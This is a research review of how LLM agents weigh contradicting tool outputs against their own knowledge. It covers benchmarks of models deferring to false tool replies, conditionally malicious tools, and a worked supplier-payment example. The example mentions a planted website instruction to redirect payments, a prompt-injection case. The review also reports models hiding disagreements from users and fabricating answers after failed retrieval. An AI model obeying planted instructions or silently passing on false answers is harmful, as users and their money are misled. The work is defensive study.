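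## What do agents do when a tool contradicts them?

Most defences for retrieval systems compare documents, but an agent that calls a calculator or a company database often gets a single reply, which it can check only against its own knowledge. In recent tests, small models nearly always accepted the tool's answer when it contradicted theirs, even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Four leading models from 2026 accepted misleading web search results in 33% to 40% of the cases where their own answer was right. Models rarely tell the user about the disagreement.

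### A test that fixes which source is right

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they always knew whether the tool, the model, both or neither was right. They started with 3,912 questions that came with working tool calls and removed duplicates, calculations and flawed questions. This left 542 facts, such as which actor played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. For each fact, they prepared a believable wrong answer of the same type. In the Potter example, the right answer was Harry Morgan and the wrong answer was McLean Stevenson, who played another commanding officer in the series.

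Each model first answered a question closed-book, with instructions to guess if unsure. It then saw the question again with the record of a tool call that had returned the right answer, a wrong answer, an error message or nothing. The test used three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 6,504 episodes. When the tool returned an answer, there were four possible cases, since the model's first answer and the tool's answer could each be right or wrong.

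| Closed-book answer | Tool return | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give that answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the closed-book answer |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Point out the conflict and decline to answer |

The second row corresponds to the planted case and the third to the update case. Varlamov and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table omits one that was not trained to follow instructions and gave too few usable answers for a full comparison.

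| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Repeated the tool when both sources were wrong | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |

These models show little judgment about when to trust the tool. By the calculation used for ClashEval, Llama does better than always copying the tool only if the tool is right in fewer than about 71% of conflicts. For the other three models, the threshold is between 40% and 44%, so they would do better than copying only if the tool were wrong in most conflicts.

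Some of the answers that models abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Qwen declined to answer 104 of 107 pilot questions when the prompt allowed it. Varlamov and colleagues treat their retention rates as upper bounds for ordinary use, but forced guessing could also lower the rates, since a model may abandon a guess more readily than an answer it knows.

In Llama and Gemma, a probe of the model's internal state usually found its own correct answer at or near the top of the candidates, even when the model went on to repeat the tool's wrong one. The probe found no trace of the model's own answer in Qwen. On an earlier version of the benchmark, editing these internal states could make a model abandon the tool's answer, but the model usually didn't give its own answer either.

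Two annotators read 120 responses to wrong tool returns, and none mentioned the disagreement. This is compatible with a true rate of mentioning it of up to 3%. A user who sees only the final answer therefore gets no hint that the model had given a different one just before.

The exact retention rates depend on how the instructions are worded. Each model's rate varied by 7 to 15 percentage points across wordings, and Qwen ranked highest of the four models under one wording and lowest under another.

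### The cost of making models resist

Making a model distrust all tools is an easy way to make it resist wrong ones. Varlamov and colleagues therefore counted a remedy as successful only if it raised retention without detectably reducing how often the model followed a right tool.

The first attempt added one sentence to the prompt. The table shows Llama's results under a single wording, so the first row differs from the figures above.

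| Added instruction | Kept a right answer | Followed a right tool | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Tool outputs may be wrong or stale | 21.0% | 75.1% | 16.4% |
| Trust your own knowledge if you are confident in it | 50.6% | 79.4% | 29.7% |
| Mention any disagreement, and decline if you can't settle it | 12.3% | 23.5% | 89.7% |

On these figures, the second of these instructions improves Llama's accuracy unless the tool is right in more than about 83% of conflicts. But its benefit varied between models and wordings. Both it and the general warning made all four models less likely to decline after a tool error. The instruction to mention disagreements made every model much less likely to follow the tool when it was right.

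Answering after an error can be the right choice. Llama gave its correct closed-book answer to 35% of the questions it knew after a permission error, compared with 9% after a message that the service was unavailable. But it also declined fewer of the questions it didn't know after the permission error, 54% compared with 90%.

Varlamov and colleagues then trained the models further on equal numbers of right and wrong tool returns and tested them on separate questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired response, raised retention by 14.3 percentage points for Llama and 17.0 for Gemma. Neither model became detectably worse at following tools that were right, and Gemma improved. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the right response over a wrong one, gave smaller gains of 5.8 and 9.3 points.

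Neither method improved Qwen's retention. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's by 41.8 points, but the model had mostly learned to ignore tools. It followed tools 27.6 points less often when they were right and declined to answer 57.7 points less often after tool errors. By the researchers' count, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and remedy made the model less likely to decline after a tool error or on an unanswerable question.

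A larger model, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, did only slightly better. It kept 21% of its right answers and followed the tool 96% of the time when the tool was right. It declined after 44% of tool errors, a lower rate than any of the smaller models had.

The form of a tool's reply can also change how much a model trusts it. Varlamov and colleagues presented the values their tools had returned as snippets from a document search. Qwen then repeated wrong values less often, by 35 points, and so did Llama, by 11, while the other three models showed no clear change. Qwen and Llama also followed correct values less often, by 25 and 12 points, so most of the difference was a general distrust of snippets. Experiments with plain documents may therefore understate how readily some models defer to tools.

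### How often do tools and memory disagree?

An earlier study, *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025), measured how often such conflicts arise. Seven models answered questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. Any difference between the two answers counted as a conflict.

| Model | Conflict | Only the tool answer right | Only the memory answer right | Neither right |
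|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3-8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |
| Watt-8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |

The paper reports an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the rates for its seven models average 39.9%. A weighted average could be higher if the models with the most conflicts had contributed more questions, but the paper gives no weights. Either average is a poor summary, because the four largest models had rates of 14% to 27% and the three smaller ones had rates of 49% to 83%.

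When only one of GPT-4o's two answers was right, its own or the one it got using a tool, the tool answer was right 73% of the time. For Groq-Llama-3-8B, the figure was only 3%. The model chooses the tool, writes the request and interprets the reply, so many of the small models' wrong "tool" answers probably came from using the tool badly. A model like Groq-Llama-3-8B should therefore trust its tools less than GPT-4o should, even if the tools are identical.

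Cheng and colleagues also report how strongly each model favors tools or memory, but these figures are hard to interpret because both formulas, as printed, always equal 1. For the three smaller models, the reported preference for memory nearly equals the share of questions without a conflict.

Warning the models about misinformation barely reduced conflicts, for example from 14.1% to 13.8% for GPT-4o. Adding retrieved documents reduced them more, to 11.5% for GPT-4o and 17.9% for Qwen. But fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean more correct answers, since two sources can agree on a wrong one.

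### When a tool is worse than no tool

A misleading tool can leave an agent worse off than one that returns nothing. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight steps to search for evidence and answer a question. The instructions and available actions stayed the same, but the tool returned either the requested evidence, no evidence, or shuffled evidence, meaning paragraphs from the wrong pages. The HotpotQA scores below are F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

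| Task | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

GPT-4o dropped to 2.8 with the shuffled text, even though it could do so well without evidence. It used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it seems to have kept searching in vain instead of falling back on what it knew. The drop therefore doesn't show that the shuffled text convinced the model of false answers. The calculator test is closer to a real contradiction, because the calculator returned plausible numbers that were off by about 10%.

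Pages related to the question but without the supporting facts were almost as harmful. Qwen scored 9.5 when its searches returned only such pages, and 39.1 when only the first search misled it and later ones worked. In another test, however, corrupting just the first search result caused much of Qwen's total loss, so the type of wrong text may matter as well as the timing.

A skeptical prompt helped only modestly. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried accepting a tool's reply only if repeated queries gave consistent results. This check helped Qwen but harmed Llama. Even when the check rejected nearly all the bad evidence, Qwen improved only a little, because it then had to answer from its own knowledge. Llama scored just 2.9 without evidence, so it had almost no useful knowledge to answer from. Qwen also tended to fail more often when its first step expressed more doubt, so cautious wording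 didn't mean that it discounted the evidence.

### Deferring to another model's prediction

Some tools return a prediction instead of a stored fact. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had agents sort research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model that classifies each paper using its text and citation links. Agents based on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave the tool's answer at least 96% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent did so about 60% of the time, but departing from the tool's answers made it less accurate.

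Deferring was often sensible here, because the tool was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter agent was without tools. In three groups of papers, divided by how many of a paper's neighbors in the citation network shared its subject, the tool was right on 30%, 44% and 71%, and the agent on 16%, 20% and 42%. Wang and Vemuri estimate that deference lowered this agent's accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points, compared with choosing the best of three versions of the agent for each paper. This estimate overstates the possible gain from better judgment, because the choice uses hindsight and one of the versions could look up the subjects of neighboring papers, which the deferring agent couldn't do.

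A better sign of poor judgment is that the 7-billion-parameter agent usually didn't check the tool's reliability. It could request a score that, according to its instructions, was higher when the tool was more likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single call, read the predicted subject and never requested the score. The prompt told agents to gather evidence with tools before answering, which explains why they called the tool but not why they adopted its answer so uniformly.

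Near-total deference may be partly specific to Qwen. Mistral-7B agreed with the same kind of tool 53% of the time, and OLMo-2-7B agreed 60% of the time. Both would have been more accurate if they had always followed the tool, which was right on 49% of papers, compared with 32% for Mistral and 36% for OLMo. Wang and Vemuri wrote a simple rule for choosing between the tool and the neighbors' subjects. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group where the neighbors were most informative but lowered it in the other two, so overall accuracy did not improve.

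### Tools that behave well at first

An agent can try an unfamiliar tool before relying on it, but a malicious tool can pass the trial. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with TRUST-BENCH, a set of 1,970 episodes adapted from existing agent tests. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls: one for an ordinary reply, one to check that replies are consistent and one in a sandbox. It then proposes a final call, and a defence decides whether to allow it. The malicious tool has the same interface as a harmless one and does damage only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, a search tool might do damage only when the agent exports data with cross-checking switched off.

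Good behavior during the trial is weak evidence that a tool is trustworthy, because a malicious tool of this kind would also behave well. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

The defence, VISTA-Guard, summarizes the trial as counts of warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers, and lists the risky and protective settings in the final call. A language model trained on such summaries then estimates the risk. Yan and colleagues score each defence as

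max(0, 100 − 2A − 1.5R),

where A is the percentage of malicious calls it allows and R the percentage of harmless calls it blocks. The best version scored 84.2, allowing 4.2% of malicious calls and blocking 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar tools its score fell to 56.9, mainly because it blocked 25.5% of harmless calls. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 50.3 there.

When GPT-5.4 judged the calls without special training, it allowed 22.2% of malicious calls and blocked 80.4% of harmless ones, which gave it a score of zero. This is a reason to be wary of relying on an untrained judge, but the comparison favors VISTA-Guard, which had trained on similar episodes.

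VISTA-Guard also needs detectable signs of a problem with the tool. In one worked example, both consistency checks had detected changes in the data before the final call. An attacker who controls the tool might suppress these signs, and Yan and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for later work. Their benchmark tests decisions about whether to allow an action, so it reveals little about when an agent should trust its own knowledge over a tool's factual claim.

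### Do stronger models resist?

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. The MemToC results and the paper-sorting experiments don't include any frontier models, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the retrieval experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, dates from 2024. TRUST-BENCH used GPT-5.4 only as a judge.

In the best newer test, from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the important part of each tool reply with something false but plausible. For example, search results named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The table shows how often a false reply displaced a correct answer that the model could give without the tool.

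| Model | Web search | Document summaries | Code results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.3% | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 44.1% | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.5% | 33.8% | 42.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 59.1% | 37.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.0% | 19.1% | 49.1% |
| Average of all 14 | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

They also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using fewer questions. These models adopted the false answer about half the time overall, and in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. They did much better than the small models in MemToC, though the questions and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. The test covers only search, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

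Models adopted false search results more often on facts that change quickly, which is reasonable if they expect their own knowledge to be out of date. But on questions they could answer without searching, the 14 models adopted the false answer more than half the time on average, even when the facts never change. All of them knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after a search. They adopted obvious errors, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, less often, but still 12.6% of the time.

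Tool errors also combined. Six models had to look up a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with another. They got at least 98% of these tasks right when both tools were correct, but between 20% and 26% when both returned false values.

The models sometimes noticed that something was wrong. They often made extra tool calls after a false reply, and some questioned the reply in their written reasoning or stated the right answer. They still gave the user the false answer, usually without a warning. Models adopted false search results and summaries about as often from a tool as from the user, though they adopted search results more often under a heading that labeled them as retrieved context. False code results were much more persuasive when they came from a tool. These findings, together with the mixed results for snippets in MemToC, suggest that no presentation is always the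 most persuasive.

Instructions to verify tool replies worked better here than on the small models. They reduced the use of false replies from all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the replies were correct. Labeling a search source as unreliable also helped somewhat, but an attacker is unlikely to label their own page that way.

Two smaller findings suggest that resistance depends on the kind of error. In *ToolGate* (2026), a wrong tool reply about an image overturned a correct answer in only 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That estimate is rough, because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the examples. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of eleven models worked out that a set of records was spatially impossible. Some accepted a checking tool's approval, although the tool had compared only the times.

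Agents are more reliable when a tool reports its failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool replies that contained no usable answer to questions about fictional companies and customers. Under a typical business prompt, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse when the reply was marked as an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the reply was marked as successful and the value was blacked out. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall fabrication rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. That step would probably not catch a plausible false value, because retrieval would appear to have succeeded.

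## How should an agent apply a rule in practice?

An agent also needs a way to weigh a tool's reply against other evidence, and the findings so far suggest six steps. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but their order and how they fit together are inferences.

| Step | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a closed-book answer and confidence before reading anything | Partly tested | An extra model call, and the confidence may be wrong |
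| 2. Read each source separately | Tested | One call per source, and trouble with questions that need several sources together |
| 3. Group the sources by likely common origin | Inferred | Honest sources that copy each other lose weight |
| 4. Ask whether the fact could have changed | Inferred | False updates get through more easily, as well as true ones |
| 5. Combine the evidence, with a limit on what one origin can contribute | Explicit combination tested, limit inferred | Someone has to estimate how reliable the sources are |
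| 6. Answer, look for an independent source, report the disagreement, or abstain | Partly tested | Delays and unanswered questions |

**Step 1.** The agent should get the model's closed-book answer first, because documents change what a model reports as its own view. The prompt should let the model say it doesn't know, although a cautious model may then decline questions it could answer. In a pilot by Varlamov and colleagues, Qwen declined some questions but answered them correctly after seeing a wrong tool return. Across models, allowing a model to decline and forcing it to guess produced the same answer on only 60% to 90% of the questions the researchers could compare.

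Recording the model's own answer lets the software detect when it conflicts with the tool's. On an earlier version of their benchmark, Varlamov and colleagues tested a switch that changed the prompt only when observable signals indicated a conflict. With Gemma, the switch raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in cases where the model was right and the tool was wrong, compared with 38 points for a switch that was told which case applied. It never changed the prompt when the two sources agreed. With Llama, it did not detectably improve accuracy. With both models, it missed about 41% of conflicts because the model had no answer to compare with the tool's.

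**Step 2.** The agent should read each source separately, so that a planted page can't change how it reads the others. Hossain and colleagues' system reads each passage with the question and a list of candidate answers, so a planted answer can get onto the list without most of the text arguing for it. On 100 passages labeled by people, the claims the system extracted were correct 91.4% of the time. The rest would be wrong before the agent applied any rule for combining claims. The agent should also record each source's date and origin for use in the next two steps.

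**Step 3.** The agent should group sources by how their information reached it, as well as by website and wording. If someone copied a database record from a web page, the record and the page have the same origin. The cautious choice is to put all sources of unknown origin in one group. This choice follows from the results on false identities, but it hasn't been tested directly.

**Step 4.** If a fact can't change, the agent can keep its closed-book confidence. Otherwise, it should lower that confidence more the longer ago its training data ended. For a database record, the relevant date is when somebody last confirmed it. Few experiments score true updates separately, so there is no good estimate of how much this step helps.

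**Step 5.** Some evidence supports using an explicit rule here instead of leaving the decision to a language model. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same extracted values as their trained statistical method, GPT-5.4 was right 71.4% of the time, about 9 points less often. The statistical method had an advantage because it had learned from labeled examples. Adding a few examples to GPT-5.4's prompt raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in a smaller test, while describing each source's typical bias added only 1.1 points. The limit on each origin is the cap from the Bayesian calculation, which still needs testing against real attacks.

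**Step 6.** The decision to decline to answer should depend on the combined evidence, because models are poor at judging when to decline. Yang and colleagues let the statistical method skip questions on which its evidence was weak. It answered 78.3% of all the questions with 85.3% accuracy, 5 points higher than when it answered every question. Language models that decided when to decline gained less than 2 points, and DeepSeek never declined.

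Hossain and colleagues found that the share of replies with unsupported claims rose by about 19 percentage points when they removed the step that chooses between answering, explaining and declining. But more than a quarter of the system's refusals and noncommittal replies were to questions it could have answered from the evidence. Lower thresholds for declining raised the share of refusals by about 9 percentage points, but unsupported claims also rose slightly.

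### Extra calls and waiting time

With five sources, the procedure takes at least seven model calls: one for the closed-book answer, five to read the sources and one to write the reply. Ordinary RAG takes one. The five readings can run at the same time, so the delay can be much shorter than that of seven consecutive calls. Hossain and colleagues used a small model to read five passages in a single batch, which took 0.42 seconds. Their whole system averaged 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG. Their system didn't generate a closed-book answer, but an agent could do so while its search is running.

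Looking for an independent source takes longer and can fail for mundane reasons. Varlamov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B made a usable tool call in 99.2% of episodes when the software named the tool and guided the format of the request. When the model was free to choose, the rate fell to 32.8%, mostly because it filled in the request incorrectly.

Hossain and colleagues suggest saving time by running the full evaluation only when the retrieved material seems likely to conflict. That works when honest sources disagree, but if an attacker has planted every search result, the results won't conflict. Comparing them with the model's closed-book answer would catch some of these attacks, though not on subjects the model knows nothing about. An agent should therefore also run the full evaluation before any action that is hard to undo, even if its sources agree.

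### When is an answer good enough to act on?

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, acting on a wrong answer would cost L, and a check that settles the matter costs C. Acting without the check is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < C, or equivalently p > 1 − C/L.

The table applies this to an agent that is 95% sure which bank account belongs to a supplier. The costs are illustrative, and verifying the account takes $25 of a colleague's time.

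| Task | Loss if wrong | Expected loss at 95% | Cheaper choice | Confidence needed to skip the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about which bank the supplier uses | $100 | $5 | Answer | 75% |
| Paying an invoice | $20,000 | $1,000 | Check first | 99.875% |

The probability that is high enough to justify giving the answer is too low to justify making the payment without a check. The check would be worthwhile even if it missed one false account in twenty. The expected cost of checking and then paying would be $25 + 0.05 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $75, far below the $1,000 expected cost of paying without checking.

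Reversibility reduces L. If the company could recall a mistaken payment in full for a fee of $200, the expected loss would be $10 and the agent could pay without checking. If it could recover 90% of the money, the expected loss would be $100, so the check would still be worthwhile. When no check is possible, the agent should compare the expected loss with the cost of doing nothing, such as a late fee.

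A model's stated confidence is far too rough to apply a threshold like 99.875%. In practice, the calculation therefore means that the agent must always check a new account before making a large payment that is hard to reverse.

The formula also assumes that p doesn't depend on the amount, which is false if someone is trying to exploit the rule. At 95% confidence, a $25 check is worthwhile only for payments above $500, so an attacker could send many invoices for $490. A limit on the total paid to an unconfirmed account would prevent this.

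### A disputed bank account

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $20,000. The company's database lists an account ending in 4471, which a colleague confirmed by phone two years ago. The supplier's website shows an account ending in 9026, with a note that earlier details are out of date.

1. The model has no closed-book answer, because it never learned this supplier's bank details. It records "unknown", so its own knowledge supports neither account.
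2. The agent reads the two sources separately. The website's note about earlier details therefore can't affect how it reads the database record.
3. A payment form linked from the website also gives 9026. The form and the web page have the same origin and count once. The database record came from a phone call, so it has a different origin.
4. Companies do change banks. If there is a 10% chance that this supplier has done so since the phone call, the odds of a change are 1 to 9 before the agent considers the website.
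5. Suppose there is a 5% chance that false details would appear on the website if the supplier hadn't changed banks. Everything on the site can then multiply the odds by at most 20, which makes them 20 to 9 in favor of the new account, or about 69%.
6. The new account is now more likely to be right, but paying it would have an expected loss of 31% of $20,000, or about $6,200. Paying the old account is more likely to be a mistake, but a cheap one. If the bank returns money sent to a closed account and sorting this out costs $100, the expected loss is about $69. A $25 check is better than either.

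The agent therefore holds the payment, reports both account numbers with their dates, and asks a colleague to call the supplier. The colleague should use the phone number already in the database, because an attacker who planted the disputed account number on the website could have planted a phone number there too.

In the planted case, the supplier replies that it hasn't changed banks. The company pays the account ending in 4471 and warns the supplier about its website.

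In the update case, the supplier confirms the new account. Suppose a call would confirm a genuine change 95% of the time and a false one once in a thousand times. The confirmation then multiplies the odds that the change is genuine by 950, to about 2,100 to 1. The expected loss from paying the new account falls to about $9, so a second $25 check isn't worthwhile. The company pays the new account and updates the database with the date and method of confirmation.

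An agent that always preferred the database would have failed in the update case, and one that always preferred the newest source would have failed in the planted one. The database could also be the corrupted source, for example if a forged email had persuaded someone to change the record. The phone call would reveal this too, unless the attacker had also replaced the phone number. The agent should therefore check when each field last changed.

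### Who may give instructions, and what to believe

The website might also include an instruction to send all payments to the new account without calling. The agent should ignore that instruction, but it should weigh the website's claim that earlier details are out of date. Reliability does not give a source authority over the agent, so a database can be highly reliable about account numbers without the agent having to follow instructions found in it.

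OpenAI's Model Spec sets out who has authority in a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* notes that the first version, from 2024, ranked tools last, so instructions in a tool's output had no authority. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, the new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk.

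Two other additions matter for an agent that makes payments. Models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. They also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task. But users can now override the principle that models should control and report side effects, as Mowshowitz points out. A company that wants a check on every new account should therefore build it into its payment software instead of relying on the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar approach for its own agents, with custom rules that users can set and a separate check before an agent acts.

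The guidance on evidence is more general. Under the updated Spec, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) recommended limiting the harm from errors by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. A new subsection covers conversations and memories, but as evidence of what people intend and prefer. These principles favor telling the user about the two account numbers, but they don't determine how much weight to give a database against a website.

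Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A model that relies more on judgment still needs information about where each account number came from and when someone last confirmed it.

The distinction between authority and evidence applies to people too. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's position, a model should warn people about a mistake but leave the decision to them. A finance manager with the right authority could therefore order the payment after seeing the warning. But if the manager only mentions that the supplier has changed banks, the agent should treat this as evidence and ask where the manager learned it, since the manager may have read the same website.

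### Do people want to see the disagreement?

Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators choose the best response in 100 conflicts between a model and a tool. The annotators had to treat the tool as a company database that was authoritative but could be wrong, and they didn't see which source was correct. They chose whether the assistant should follow the tool, use the model's own knowledge, present both answers or abstain, and marked whether it should mention the disagreement.

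The two annotators generally preferred a response that pointed out the disagreement to one that silently picked a side. Where neither source was right, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. In the 30 scenarios where only the model was right, neither annotator chose simply to follow the tool. They agreed well on which of the four responses to choose, scoring 0.785 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They gave the same label 94% of the time on whether to mention the disagreement, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.237 because both wanted it mentioned in nearly every case.

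This is weak evidence about users, because both annotators helped write the paper. People who study these conflicts may care more about seeing them than someone who wants a quick answer does. The experiment also didn't measure whether seeing both answers helps people choose correctly, or whether frequent warnings lead them to stop reading.

Users may want to see disagreements, but asking the model to mention them can also make it reject correct tools, as happened with the instruction that Varlamov and colleagues tried. A safer design would have ordinary software compare the recorded answers and add the notice to the reply, so that the model never receives an instruction that could change its choice. This proposal is an inference. The software would also miss conflicts in which the model had no closed-book answer, unless it compared the sources with each other.

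### Errors that stay in memory

A wrong answer can do further damage if the agent saves it. Suppose the agent reads the false account number on Monday and writes it in its notes. On Friday it finds the same number in its notes and on the website. If it counts sources, it would treat them as independent confirmation. After a few more tasks, the number could also appear in summaries and drafts the agent wrote.

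The notes should therefore record each claim's origin and date, and whether anyone has confirmed it. In step 3, the agent then groups each note with the page it came from. When the supplier confirms or denies the change, the agent should update the original note and everything derived from it. These precautions follow from the procedure, but they need testing in agents that run for weeks.

Keeping the original source also helps with reading errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the values GPT-5.4 extracted from written records matched the underlying data 93.1% of the time. An agent that saved only the extracted values would carry the errors in the other 7% into every later decision and could not detect them. In 6.8% of the test questions, none of the five sources directly gave the right answer, even when read perfectly. An agent that always saves the best-supported answer would store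 a false one in these cases, so its notes also need a way to record that a question is still open.
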